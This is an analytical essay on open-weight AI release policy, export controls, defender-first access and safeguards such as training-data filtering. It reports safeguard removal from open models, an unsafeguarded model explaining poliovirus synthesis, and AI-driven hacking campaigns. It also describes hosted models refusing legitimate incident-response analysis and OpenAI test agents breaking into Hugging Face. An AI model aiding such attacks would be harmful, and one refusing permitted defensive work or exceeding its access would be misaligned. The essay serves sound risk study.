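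Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without publishing the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company also strengthened the model's security after concern about open-weight models and hacking. But Alibaba probably kept the weights closed more for revenue than for safety. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the move to closed weights to September 2025, when Alibaba launched an earlier flagship without releasing them, and attributes the move to the company's aim of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue.

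This restraint may last longer because Alibaba profits from selling access to its best model, whether or not it worries about misuse. Alibaba could lose this incentive if open releases became more profitable. It also plans to publish smaller models from the same series, so some of the flagship's skills will probably reach the public anyway.

Others still publish but take more precautions. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models before release. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Meta, an American company, plans to publish the weights of a new version of its Muse Spark model.

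### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government could lower $r$ for all of these companies at once. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries also introduced a temporary requirement, effective immediately, to register such exports in advance.

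KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that China's planned export bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, would fall under the licence rules. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the licence rules would apply only if these models were also trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The number of models covered depends heavily on which report is right.

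It is even less clear how the rules would affect open-weight releases. The commerce ministry says it wants to keep tools for writing malicious code away from "non-state actors or malicious entities", which is close to an argument for access denial. But according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports connected with open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter had registered them. Exempting models that are already public makes sense, because controlling them would achieve little. Control could still work when a new model is first published. If first publication also qualifies for an automatic licence, the government will record each dangerous release without preventing any.

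The size threshold creates another gap. Smaller models gradually acquire the skills of larger ones, so more and more models with a given capability will fall below the limit of 2 trillion parameters unless the government lowers it.

### Marginal risk

DeepSeek's freedom to publish models weaker than the best open one rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) endorse this idea in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. They say the added risk is minimal if a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but complain that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with these alternatives.

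The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline. A useful baseline is what an attacker could actually obtain, which may be far below the frontier. Suppose an open-weight candidate is as good at biology as a leading hosted model, but the hosted model refuses to discuss dangerous viruses and its developer closes the accounts of people who keep asking. The candidate is no more skilled than the hosted model, but an attacker would get much more from a private copy of it without safeguards. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues set the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open weights than for hosted models.

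Small increments also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. But after ten releases, the chance is 1.63 times what it was at the start, and after twenty it is 2.65 times. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the whole series has changed which releases are acceptable.

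A fixed limit, such as allowing no open model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, would stop this accumulation. But once somebody has broken the limit and equally capable copies are in circulation, a developer that withholds its own model denies researchers and businesses the benefits while preventing almost no harm. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a developer that is deciding about one model and can't change the baseline, but a poor one for a government or a group of developers large enough to determine what the baseline will be.

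### Hardware and running costs

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one can be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has more than 2 trillion parameters, which take up more than 4 terabytes at two bytes each. To answer questions at a useful speed, the model needs its parameters in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes more than 50 of them. Users can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, it would need at least 13 chips and lose some quality.

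Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates 71 billion at a time, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. This design reduces calculation, but the computer still needs quick access to all the parameters because the next token may require any of them.

Thirteen such chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, which is more than most individuals can afford. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But an attacker can rent the chips for a few dollars an hour each, so an evening's work might cost a few hundred dollars. Governments can require rental companies to check customers' identities, although a private file on a rented server is hard to inspect.

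The ARTEX campaign gives some idea of the running costs. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $2,100 at Qwen4-Max's price of $1.50 per million input tokens. Vapor Panda mainly used DeepSeek, so its actual bill was different. The estimate leaves out the planning agents' output and the other agents' work, but it also ignores the discounts that companies often give on text a model has already read, and agents reread a great deal.

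A $2,100 bill would deter a curious student, but hardly a ransomware gang hoping for a large payment, and certainly not a state. An attacker must pay it again for each comparable intrusion, which limits how many targets an attacker with little money can pursue at once, though this limit will loosen as prices fall.

### Skill and materials

Some skills can be copied as easily as the model itself. Removing a model's safeguards takes expertise, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. ARTEX does something similar for hacking, because its planner contains part of what an attacker would otherwise have to learn. CrowdStrike believes that one campaign that used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions was probably the work of an individual.

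Laboratory skill is harder to copy than a model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recounts how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told an open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. But producing the virus would still be much harder than getting the answer, because in the lab cells die, samples get contaminated and beginners can't tell what went wrong.

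In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how far a model closes that gap. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, either with language models or with only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core steps, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though chance could explain this. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

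Materials remain scarce even after the instructions become free. A biological attack needs DNA, cells and equipment, which nobody can download, and suppliers can check who orders them. If police confiscate a culture, they take it out of circulation. The economics of drug seizures therefore still apply to materials.

Cyberattacks need fewer physical materials, but stolen passwords and access keys play a similar role. A thief can copy them as easily as a model, but their owner can make every copy useless by changing the password or revoking the key, which the owner of a dangerous model has no way to do.

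### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

MacCarthy supports a ban on open-weight models that fail a government safety assessment, but he calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. He objects that the American government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open models. He thinks it makes no sense to review one version of Muse Spark and exempt the next because Meta plans to publish its weights.

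The usual objection is that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary firms and users would avoid it. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still get them.

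Restricting a dangerous model is more like restricting illegal images than guns, because a confiscated gun can't be restored from a copy. Platforms remove illegal images and most people never come across them, though a determined person can still find them. Removing dangerous models in the same way would help against opportunistic actors but hardly at all against sophisticated ones.

Whether it would be enough depends on how much the ban weakens defenders. In the earlier example, opportunistic actors account for 1.0 expected attacks a year and sophisticated actors for 0.5. Suppose a ban prevents half of the opportunistic attacks and none of the sophisticated ones, so the total falls from 1.5 to 1.0. If defenders obey the ban and lose a tool they relied on, attacks become more likely to succeed, and a 50% rise in the success rate would cancel the gain. But if each sophisticated attack does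 ten times as much damage as an opportunistic one, the ban reduces total damage by only 8%, and a 9% rise in the success rate would cancel that. These numbers are invented, but a ban seems likely to do more harm than good when the worst attackers can easily evade it and defenders really need the model.

A narrow ban is less likely to have this problem than a broad one, because defenders could switch to hosted models or to open ones that passed the assessment. The objections to broad restrictions are stronger. According to an analysis on Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon such controls and rely more on the firms that provide access to models. Lawfare reports that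 more than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions.

The objection that rules restrain only the law-abiding is also much weaker if the rule applies before publication. It holds for people who download models, because they are numerous and often anonymous. But the developers of frontier models are large companies with offices, investors and chips they can't easily hide. A law that stops one of them from publishing a model keeps it from everyone, including criminals, unless somebody steals it or another developer releases an equivalent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

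In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off two of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all its customers worldwide. No comparable order could have switched off Kimi K3. The government had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to the two models, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restrictions.

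However, American and Chinese laws can't stop developers in the other country from publishing a model. If ten developers were equally likely to release one, five in each country, a perfectly effective law in one country would raise the chance of no open copy from 35% to 59%. Laws in both would raise it to 100%, leaving aside theft and developers elsewhere. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China, and thinks that applying the same safety rules to every model sold in America would give the United States something to bargain with.

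### Defensive tools copy too

Free copying also benefits defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for flaws in its software, without sending patient records to an outside company. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, credit open weights with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. A defender with its own copy also doesn't depend on a provider, whereas anyone using Fable 5 to protect a network in June lost access to the model overnight because of a decision unrelated to them.

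Defenders can share detection rules, which are much smaller than models. ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, so one company can write a rule that searches for those traces and give it to everybody. Attackers can remove the name just as easily, but Kaspersky found that AI-directed intrusions still involve familiar actions on the victim's machines, which existing security software can detect.

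The difficulty for defenders is having to use these tools in many places. One group with one copy of ARTEX could attack 200 organisations, whereas each of the 200 has to install the patch, run the detection software and read the alerts. CrowdStrike observed that the attackers looked for systems where nobody had installed detection. At one Greek government body, they got in with authentication keys that came from a 2022 file and had probably not been changed since. A free defensive agent might have found those keys, but someone there would still have had to run it and replace them.

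## Delaying access and giving it to defenders first

Repairing hundreds of separate systems takes time, and a developer can give defenders more of it by delaying public access to a dangerous capability. Under defender-first access, the developer gives selected defenders the model during the delay, so they can start work before attackers have the same tool. The head start helps most if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute.

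### Two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, mainly by keeping their newest models private. Open equivalents already take months or years to appear, and she considers that gap valuable. Governments and developers can also get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming, so that defenders start sooner.

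Toner's example of a forecast is that models will help people make known pathogens. AI companies had begun running uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Toner concluded that the buffer had already begun. The later trial by Hong and colleagues detected no such help in the laboratory, which suggests that her warning came early. Preparing too early wastes some money, but an epidemic that nobody prepared for would be much worse.

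Forecasting has the advantage that nobody loses access. But some defensive work, such as using the model to search old software for flaws, can't begin until the model exists.

The buffer can also end suddenly. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. ARTEX was a mild example, since it let attackers do more with existing models. She also doubts that adaptation would keep up if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic or geopolitical turmoil.

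### How far open models lag behind

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough estimate of the buffer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

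This method favors open models. Epoch AI resampled its test data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the best estimate for the open model has to be higher than the leader's, the gap grows to six months.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made more direct measurements for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, includes results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

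| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

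The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of a newer model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the lag grew again after July.

The general figures may understate the gap. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and closed developers sometimes keep their best models private. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests can overstate it if the companies hosting an open model run it badly. AISI's results may also overstate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and a determined attacker would.

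An average lag is also a poor guide to the next big jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking skill that AISI had seen since it began testing. Three months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Moonshot's new open-weight model well behind the best American ones. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) Given known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program in 41 tries, while the best models did so in about 20.

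But Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models completed six or seven of ten. One in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success if each is independent. Real networks would be harder to break into, because the simulation had no defenders or alarms. Still, attackers may be able to use a capability some time before open models match the average scores of the best closed models.

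People may also gain access to a model's capabilities before or after its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it published the weights, and the model's safeguards did not stop the testers from using it for hacking tasks. But Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which puts a private copy out of reach for many small attackers and defenders.

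Making closed models widely available may also shorten the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work, which means training a model on the answers of Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, a widely available hosted model helps competitors build a substitute for it, and limiting access to known customers would slow them down.

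### Whether attackers or defenders wait longer

A restriction can delay attackers and defenders by different amounts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. In the paper, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both lack the restricted AI model and look for a substitute. Each group finds one at a constant rate, $\lambda_S$ a year for the attackers and $\lambda_D$ for the defenders. For a group with rate $\lambda$, the chance of having a substitute after $t$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years.

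If an attacker has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose the attacker could expect to steal the weights once every two years (a rate of 0.5 a year) and to find an equivalent open release once every six months (a rate of 2). The combined rate is 2.5 a year, so the average wait is 0.4 years, or just under five months.

Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. With a discount rate $\rho$, a group that gets access at time $T$ and keeps it has access worth $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$ in discounted years. The average over all possible values of $T$ is

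$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda+\rho)}$$

This rises with $\lambda$, so withholding the model gives attackers more access time than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S$ is greater than $\lambda_D$. In Commey's baseline, $\rho$ is 0.35, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_S = 0.95$ a year and defenders at $\lambda_D = 0.70$. Attackers then have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90. Both would have 2.86 if the developer published the model at once, so withholding it reduces attackers' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95.

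Withholding may still be worthwhile, because it delays attackers too, and a day of attacker access may do more harm than a day of defender access prevents. Commey also leaves opportunistic attackers out of this comparison. They gain the most from publication because they have few other routes to a substitute. In the baseline, after a year of withholding, 39% of sophisticated attackers, 50% of defenders and nearly all opportunistic attackers would still lack a substitute. Publishing at the start would have given all of them the model.

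It is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders find substitutes faster. A criminal group can use stolen accounts and ignore licences, while a hospital needs approval from its lawyers and purchasing department. But defenders can download open-weight models too, and large security companies often get new models before anyone else. The answer probably differs between a security company and a small hospital, so a single rate for all defenders hides much of this variation.

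### The chance that defenders deploy first

Commey's most useful formula is for a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at once and the developer publishes it $\tau$ years later. Defenders put their protection in place at a rate $\mu$, and attackers find a substitute at a rate $\lambda$. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before publication is

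$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers if there is no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window.

Commey's baseline value for $\mu$ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take almost five months on average. If we treat Epoch AI's four-month lag as the attackers' average wait, $\lambda$ is 3 a year. With a window of four months, the formula gives 0.45 × 0.84, or 38%. A longer window can't raise this above 45%, because attackers find a substitute first more than half the time.

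| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 4-month window | 8-month window | No publication |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| 2.4 months | 4 months | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| 4.8 months | 8 months | 46% | 58% | 63% |

Doubling the length of the window raises the chance from 38% to 44%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 58%. At least with these inputs, a developer with a limited budget would do better to pay for engineers who write and install patches than to wait longer. In a more extreme example from Commey, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, and a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

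Defenders' prospects are even worse when protection is slow to build. If a vaccine takes five years on average and attackers need four months, the chance that the vaccine is ready first is about 6%, even without a deadline. Forecasting matters more than delay in these cases because it lets defenders start work before the dangerous model exists.

The formula is pessimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. That might be true of a thief, but open-weight models tend to follow the leaders after a gap of several months. If a substitute always took exactly four months to appear, 57% of defenders would finish in time, and 77% would if it always took seven. Second, the formula treats a late defence as a complete failure, although a patch installed in the fifth month still stops attacks in the sixth.

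In another respect it is optimistic, because it describes one representative defender. If many organisations work at the same speed, on average 38% of them finish in time, and attackers can then concentrate on the other 62%. The formula also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders.

### Which release policy does best

When comparing whole policies, Commey also accounts for opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wider use, and a one-off loss for harm that follows because nobody can recall a published model. The four policies are keeping the model under the developer's control, giving defenders access for a period before publishing the model, releasing the weights openly at once with default safeguards, and releasing them openly at once with minimal restrictions.

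He ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them and the defender-first window in 31.3%. Permanent control did best in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These percentages are shares of scenarios that Commey chose, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. They also change a lot with the ranges he allowed. Permanent control came out best in 7.7% of scenarios with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Commey describes its inputs as illustrative.

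The amount of opportunistic misuse had one of the largest effects. Control won 2.5% of scenarios in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. How quickly attackers found substitutes mattered less. Control's share fell from 25.3% when they were slowest to 12.9% when they were fastest. The value Commey put on wider access mattered more than attackers' speed, so people who agree about attackers could still reach different conclusions if they disagree about the benefits of open models.

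Some of his assumptions favour publication. In the main set of scenarios, removable safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse, and the one-off loss from publishing is similar in size to the ordinary gains and losses. For a capability that could kill millions of people, he would have to assume a far larger loss, which would favour control or a very long delay.

With his baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. That is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation. The result also depends on his assumption that attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, which is about three times the lag that Epoch AI measured. If the lag is closer to Epoch's four months, an equivalent model would usually be available long before the window closed.

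### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before models with similar capabilities spread.

The head start was short in at least one respect, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model behind the April jump in AISI's tests, as a hosted service on 23 April. Attackers could not get their own copy of the model, so the release shortened the head start but did not end it. By late July, anyone with enough chips could also run Kimi K3, which was weaker but could sometimes break into a poorly defended network by itself.

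How much Glasswing helped depends on what its members fixed and how many users installed the fixes before attackers had comparable tools. The number of flaws found doesn't measure this, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. Commey lists the time from model access to working protection among the quantities nobody has measured. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to pass flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. It had begun taking in reports, but the announcement also gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

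Some evidence suggests that repair is the bottleneck. In late October so many critical flaws became public, including one in the code-hosting software GitLab, that people started calling the month Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs.

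That may be right in the long run. In the short run, attackers can learn where to look from a published flaw, and an overloaded team takes longer to make each repair. If defenders in the earlier example worked half as fast, their chance of finishing within a four-month window would fall from 38% to 22%. Giving more people a tool that finds flaws could make this worse unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

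### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted a model's advanced cyber capabilities rather than the whole model. In September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

Unlike withholding the model altogether, this approach lets ordinary users keep using it for everything else. But it relies on safeguards around a model that many people can reach, and an attacker may find a way past them. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can at least repair a safeguard that fails.

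By November open models had come close to OpenAI's restricted tools on some tests. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from the-geek.ru, describes tests that the company Vals ran on simulated corporate networks. According to the report, Daybreak is OpenAI's most advanced cyber model and is available only to trusted partners. It completed 81% of the tasks on average, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

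If that result holds up, trusted partners have only a small advantage in attacking simple networks. The head of Vals suggests that limits on closed models may achieve less than their developers hoped. But two tests can't show that the lag has disappeared. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the strongest closed models still clearly led in the hardest and longest operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks without losing track of its plan. Selective access is probably most useful for the capabilities those operations require, and least useful for ones that a cheap open model already has.

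### The June 2026 export directive

The American order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows what can happen when a government restricts access quickly. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, citing national security. The order restricted access for foreigners, including those living in the United States. *The crypto wars are back*, a post by the security company Corgea, says the restriction also covered Anthropic's own employees who weren't citizens.

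The directive restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who attacks and who defends. A German hospital may run the same software as an American one, and the directive did not restrict American criminals. Once Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, the directive delayed attackers without giving any defender a head start.

Corgea says the government lifted the controls about three weeks later. Fable 5 became available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 only to a limited group. That restriction is closer to defender-first access than the original order was.

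Luta Security, another security company, objects that the prompts that caused the alarm were ordinary defensive requests. Defenders ask a model to find the bugs in a file, fix them and write tests to check that the fixes work. In Luta's view, nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months anyway.

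The point about defensive requests is strong, since the knowledge needed to repair a flaw is often enough to exploit it. The ban was too short for the point about substitutes to be as strong: if attackers wait four months on average for an equally good model, only about 16% would find one within three weeks. The order may have prevented some attacks in that time, but there is no count of these or of the repairs that defenders had to postpone.

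An article in Lawfare accepts that a model of this kind could give a hostile group real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. But it points out that three years of American controls on chips did not produce a lasting lead over China. Corgea similarly complains that the shutdown mostly gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A three-week shutdown was too short to help them much, but it gave customers who feared another one a reason to consider other models.

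The legal basis was also in doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, although users of a hosted model receive only its answers. A government that wants to use delay as a safety measure would need clearer powers, and would need to have a way to exempt defenders before it issues the order.

### Favouritism and excluded defenders

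When a developer chooses who gets a model first, it will tend to choose large companies it already knows. They get better protection and perhaps a commercial advantage, while organizations such as small hospitals wait. Commey points out that a company earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction improves security, so it may restrict more than is good for society. But a company may also publish a model to weaken a competitor, leaving other people to suffer the harm from misuse.

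Organisations excluded from early access can still benefit if the selected defenders maintain widely used software. A repair to a common web server can reach thousands of hospitals through automatic updates. This is a reason to choose defenders by how many other people they protect, and to give open-source maintainers priority over banks that would only check their own systems. Repairs to shared software don't help organisations that rely on custom software or on old software that nobody maintains. Those organisations need someone to find and fix the flaws for them, which early access alone won't provide.

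A wider programme reaches more defenders but is harder to keep secure. If each member has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the annual chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 members and over 99% with 500. A large programme is therefore much safer with hosted access, which the developer can cut off, than with copies of the model file.

Defenders can also be denied AI help during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Commey, Hugging Face's responders first tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The responders finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive records inside the company.

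It is only one case, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how quickly the providers could have lifted them. But it shows that an older open-weight model can be more useful to a defender than a more capable one that refuses the task. Commey suggests that critical organisations keep an approved model ready on their own computers. Providers could also set up an emergency mode for identified responders, with each use logged and reviewed afterwards.

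Another objection is that the most dangerous attackers may already have the capability the developer is withholding. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that China has announced two or three programmes that find software flaws about as well as Mythos. If this is true, keeping Mythos from Chinese state hackers achieves little, and American defenders who can't use it are worse off. The same holds in Commey's model when an attacker already has a substitute. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the other misuse and any irreversible harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. Selective access reduces that loss while still keeping the model from opportunistic attackers who have nothing as good.

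Finally, somebody has to decide when the delay ends. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details after a fixed period. Google allowed 90 days when it broke SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data hasn't changed. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes a similar procedure for open-weight models, without a fixed deadline. A developer would test for new kinds of harm and disclose them, then publish the weights only once society could withstand everyone having the model. Its author only about half endorses the idea, mainly because testers may miss harms that millions of users later discover.

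A commenter replied that this would amount to a ban, since software makers and DNA suppliers would have no reason to hurry. The author suggests fining those that delay. A fixed deadline would put pressure on them without fines, but a dangerous model would be published even if they were late. That risk may be acceptable for most software flaws, because users can still install the patch afterwards, but it would be reckless if the model could help with a pathogen that has no vaccine.

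Holding a model back until defenders are ready works only while the developer controls when the capability becomes available. If a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model, defenders have only until that release to prepare, and the developer can do more good by giving them its own model early than by continuing to wait. DeepSeek's new policy on publishing weights could delay such a release, but defenders can't rely on that. They should expect to have months rather than years, and set priorities according to what they can repair in that time.

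## Safer versions of released models

A developer that publishes a model can still try to make it less useful to attackers. This lowers the harm per use in the formula for total harm, rather than the number of users. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous material from its training text, or train it so that later changes don't easily restore a dangerous skill. These measures must keep working after release, when nobody can monitor the copies. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs help little, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

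### Trained refusals

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of text. During post-training, which is much shorter, the developer rewards useful answers and teaches the model to refuse questions such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Learning to refuse doesn't erase what the model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares this later training to a wrapper around abilities that remain underneath.

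In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues altered gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so that it refused almost no dangerous requests but kept its general abilities. People have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

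### Removing dangerous material from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether knowledge is harder to add to a model that never had it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

The filter first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list common in writing about dangerous biology to raise concern. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and stayed in the training data. In the main phase of training, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the shorter final phase, they removed every flagged document for one model (about 9%). For another, they used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, and removed only the flagged documents it classified as dangerous (about 5%). Running the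 classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to those a bioweapon maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without comparing it to the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge didn't fall.

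The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison. Companies often train open models on their own documents, so they could disable such safeguards without meaning to.

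In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost around a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than the chips. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. These requirements would stop most opportunistic actors, but probably not a state weapons programme, which already employs the experts.

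A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is true of a single fact, but a novice with fifty technical papers could still benefit from a model that explains and combines them.

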